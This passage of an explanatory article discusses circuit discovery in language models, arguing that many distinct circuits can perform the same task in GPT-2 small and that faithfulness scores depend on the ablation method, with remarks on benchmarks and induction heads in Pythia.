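| Share of all connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |

The two circuits share only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in at least one of them. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe this as close to chance, but two random selections of these sizes would share about 46 connections. The circuits share about twice as many, even though the search penalised overlap. Some excess is unsurprising, because a working circuit needs connected paths from input to output.

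As the researchers extended the search to 20 circuits, the set of connections shared by all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with only three connections, and the search could still find another good circuit after they excluded any one of the three. They report similar results with other search methods, and offer a mathematical argument that superposition makes alternative circuits likely.

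They conclude that circuit discovery finds real causes of a model's behaviour, but that researchers should not call any one result *the* circuit for a task. They think several circuits support the task at once in the intact model, unlike backup heads, which become important only after an ablation.

### What the alternatives do and do not establish

The experiment shows that good performance in isolation doesn't single out one circuit, but it is less clear that the intact model uses all of these circuits. Testing circuit A involves switching off more than 96% of the model's connections, and components may then work together in a way that those connections normally prevent.

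The results of removing each circuit make this a serious possibility. Removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 connections in place, along with most of the rest of the model. If B worked independently, we would expect the model still to do the task, but its accuracy is 46.2%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the remaining connections outside B interfere with it.

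The three-connection circuit raises a similar doubt. In Wang and colleagues' account, even the shorter route for information about the repeated name runs through a duplicate-token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover, which requires at least four connections from input to output. A circuit with only three must use a different method, which the full model may not rely on.

Accuracy is also a lenient measure, because a circuit gets a prompt right if it gives the correct name even a slightly higher probability than the other name. In GPT-2 small, the average logit difference between the names is 3.56. A circuit with a difference of 0.1 on every prompt would have perfect accuracy but would reproduce less than 3% of the model's average difference.

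Prompts on which the model makes mistakes would be more informative. GPT-2 small often prefers the wrong name if "Mary" appears an extra time. If circuit A made the same mistakes and circuit B did not, A would be the better account of how the model works, even though both are perfect on the original prompts.

### Faithfulness depends on what replaces the rest

A faithfulness score also depends on what researchers replace the removed connections with. Many methods use values from another prompt or averages over many prompts. Chen, Jin and colleagues instead set the removed connections to zero. They call a circuit a "sheaf" if it still works under this stricter condition, and note that circuits found by the usual methods typically fail it.

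Suppose a model needs two pieces of information to complete a sentence with "Mary": that a name should come next, and which name it should be. If researchers replace the values of connections outside the circuit with their averages over similar prompts, those connections still carry the information that a name comes next, so the circuit has to supply only the choice between names. If researchers set those values to zero instead, the circuit must supply both. The same circuit might keep 90% of the logit difference in the first test and 10% in the second.

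Replacing the components outside a circuit with averages is suitable for finding the components that distinguish one name from another, but the resulting circuit depends on the rest of the model for context. Replacing them with zeros tests whether the circuit can work alone, but gives its components unusual input. A faithfulness score is therefore meaningful only if the ablation method is known. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported, for example, was measured with outside heads replaced by averages.

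Smaller choices, such as which token hides a word, can also affect the result. Li, Sen and colleagues estimated the importance of connections by comparing normal prompts with prompts in which a mask token hid the relevant words. When they hid the words with other tokens, the rankings of connections had correlations of 0.71–0.72 with the original. The rankings were broadly similar, but a connection near the cutoff could easily enter or leave the circuit.

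### What circuit-discovery benchmarks measure

Several methods find circuits automatically. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal hurts the model's performance enough. Edge attribution patching, which Li, Sen and colleagues used, estimates the effects of all these removals from gradients. Other methods, including the one that Chen, Jin and colleagues adapted, learn which connections to keep by optimising the whole selection together. According to their review, these methods tend to perform best.

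Some benchmarks test circuit-finding methods on transformers whose circuits are known. Tracr, for example, translates a program into a transformer's weights, so researchers can check how much of the intended circuit a method recovers. Other benchmarks use ordinary language models, whose correct circuits are unknown. MIB, a 2025 benchmark, gives higher scores to methods that preserve a model's performance with fewer components.

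Chen, Jin and colleagues object that both approaches assume a single correct or minimal circuit. A method could get a low score for finding a circuit that works as well as the intended one but differs from it. On an ordinary language model, a method could get a high score for a very small circuit that the model doesn't normally use.

The objection is stronger for ordinary models. In a compiled model, researchers know the program's steps, so they can tell whether an alternative circuit follows them. Applying the overlap penalty to a compiled model would be a useful test. If the search still found many accurate circuits that skipped steps of the program, accuracy in isolation would be a poor guide to the mechanism.

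### One mechanism in several heads

Different components can also share the same mechanism. Chen, Luo and Pan selected the 100,000 training texts that most strengthened one induction head in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. These texts influenced the other induction heads roughly ten times as much as they influenced most heads of other kinds. Adding or removing texts chosen for one induction head also changed the others.

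The training data seem to favour induction in general, without determining which head performs it. Removing one induction head tests whether the model depends on that head, but doesn't test whether other heads do the same thing. To find out whether a model needs induction, researchers have to disable every head that performs it, including any that start only after the others are gone.
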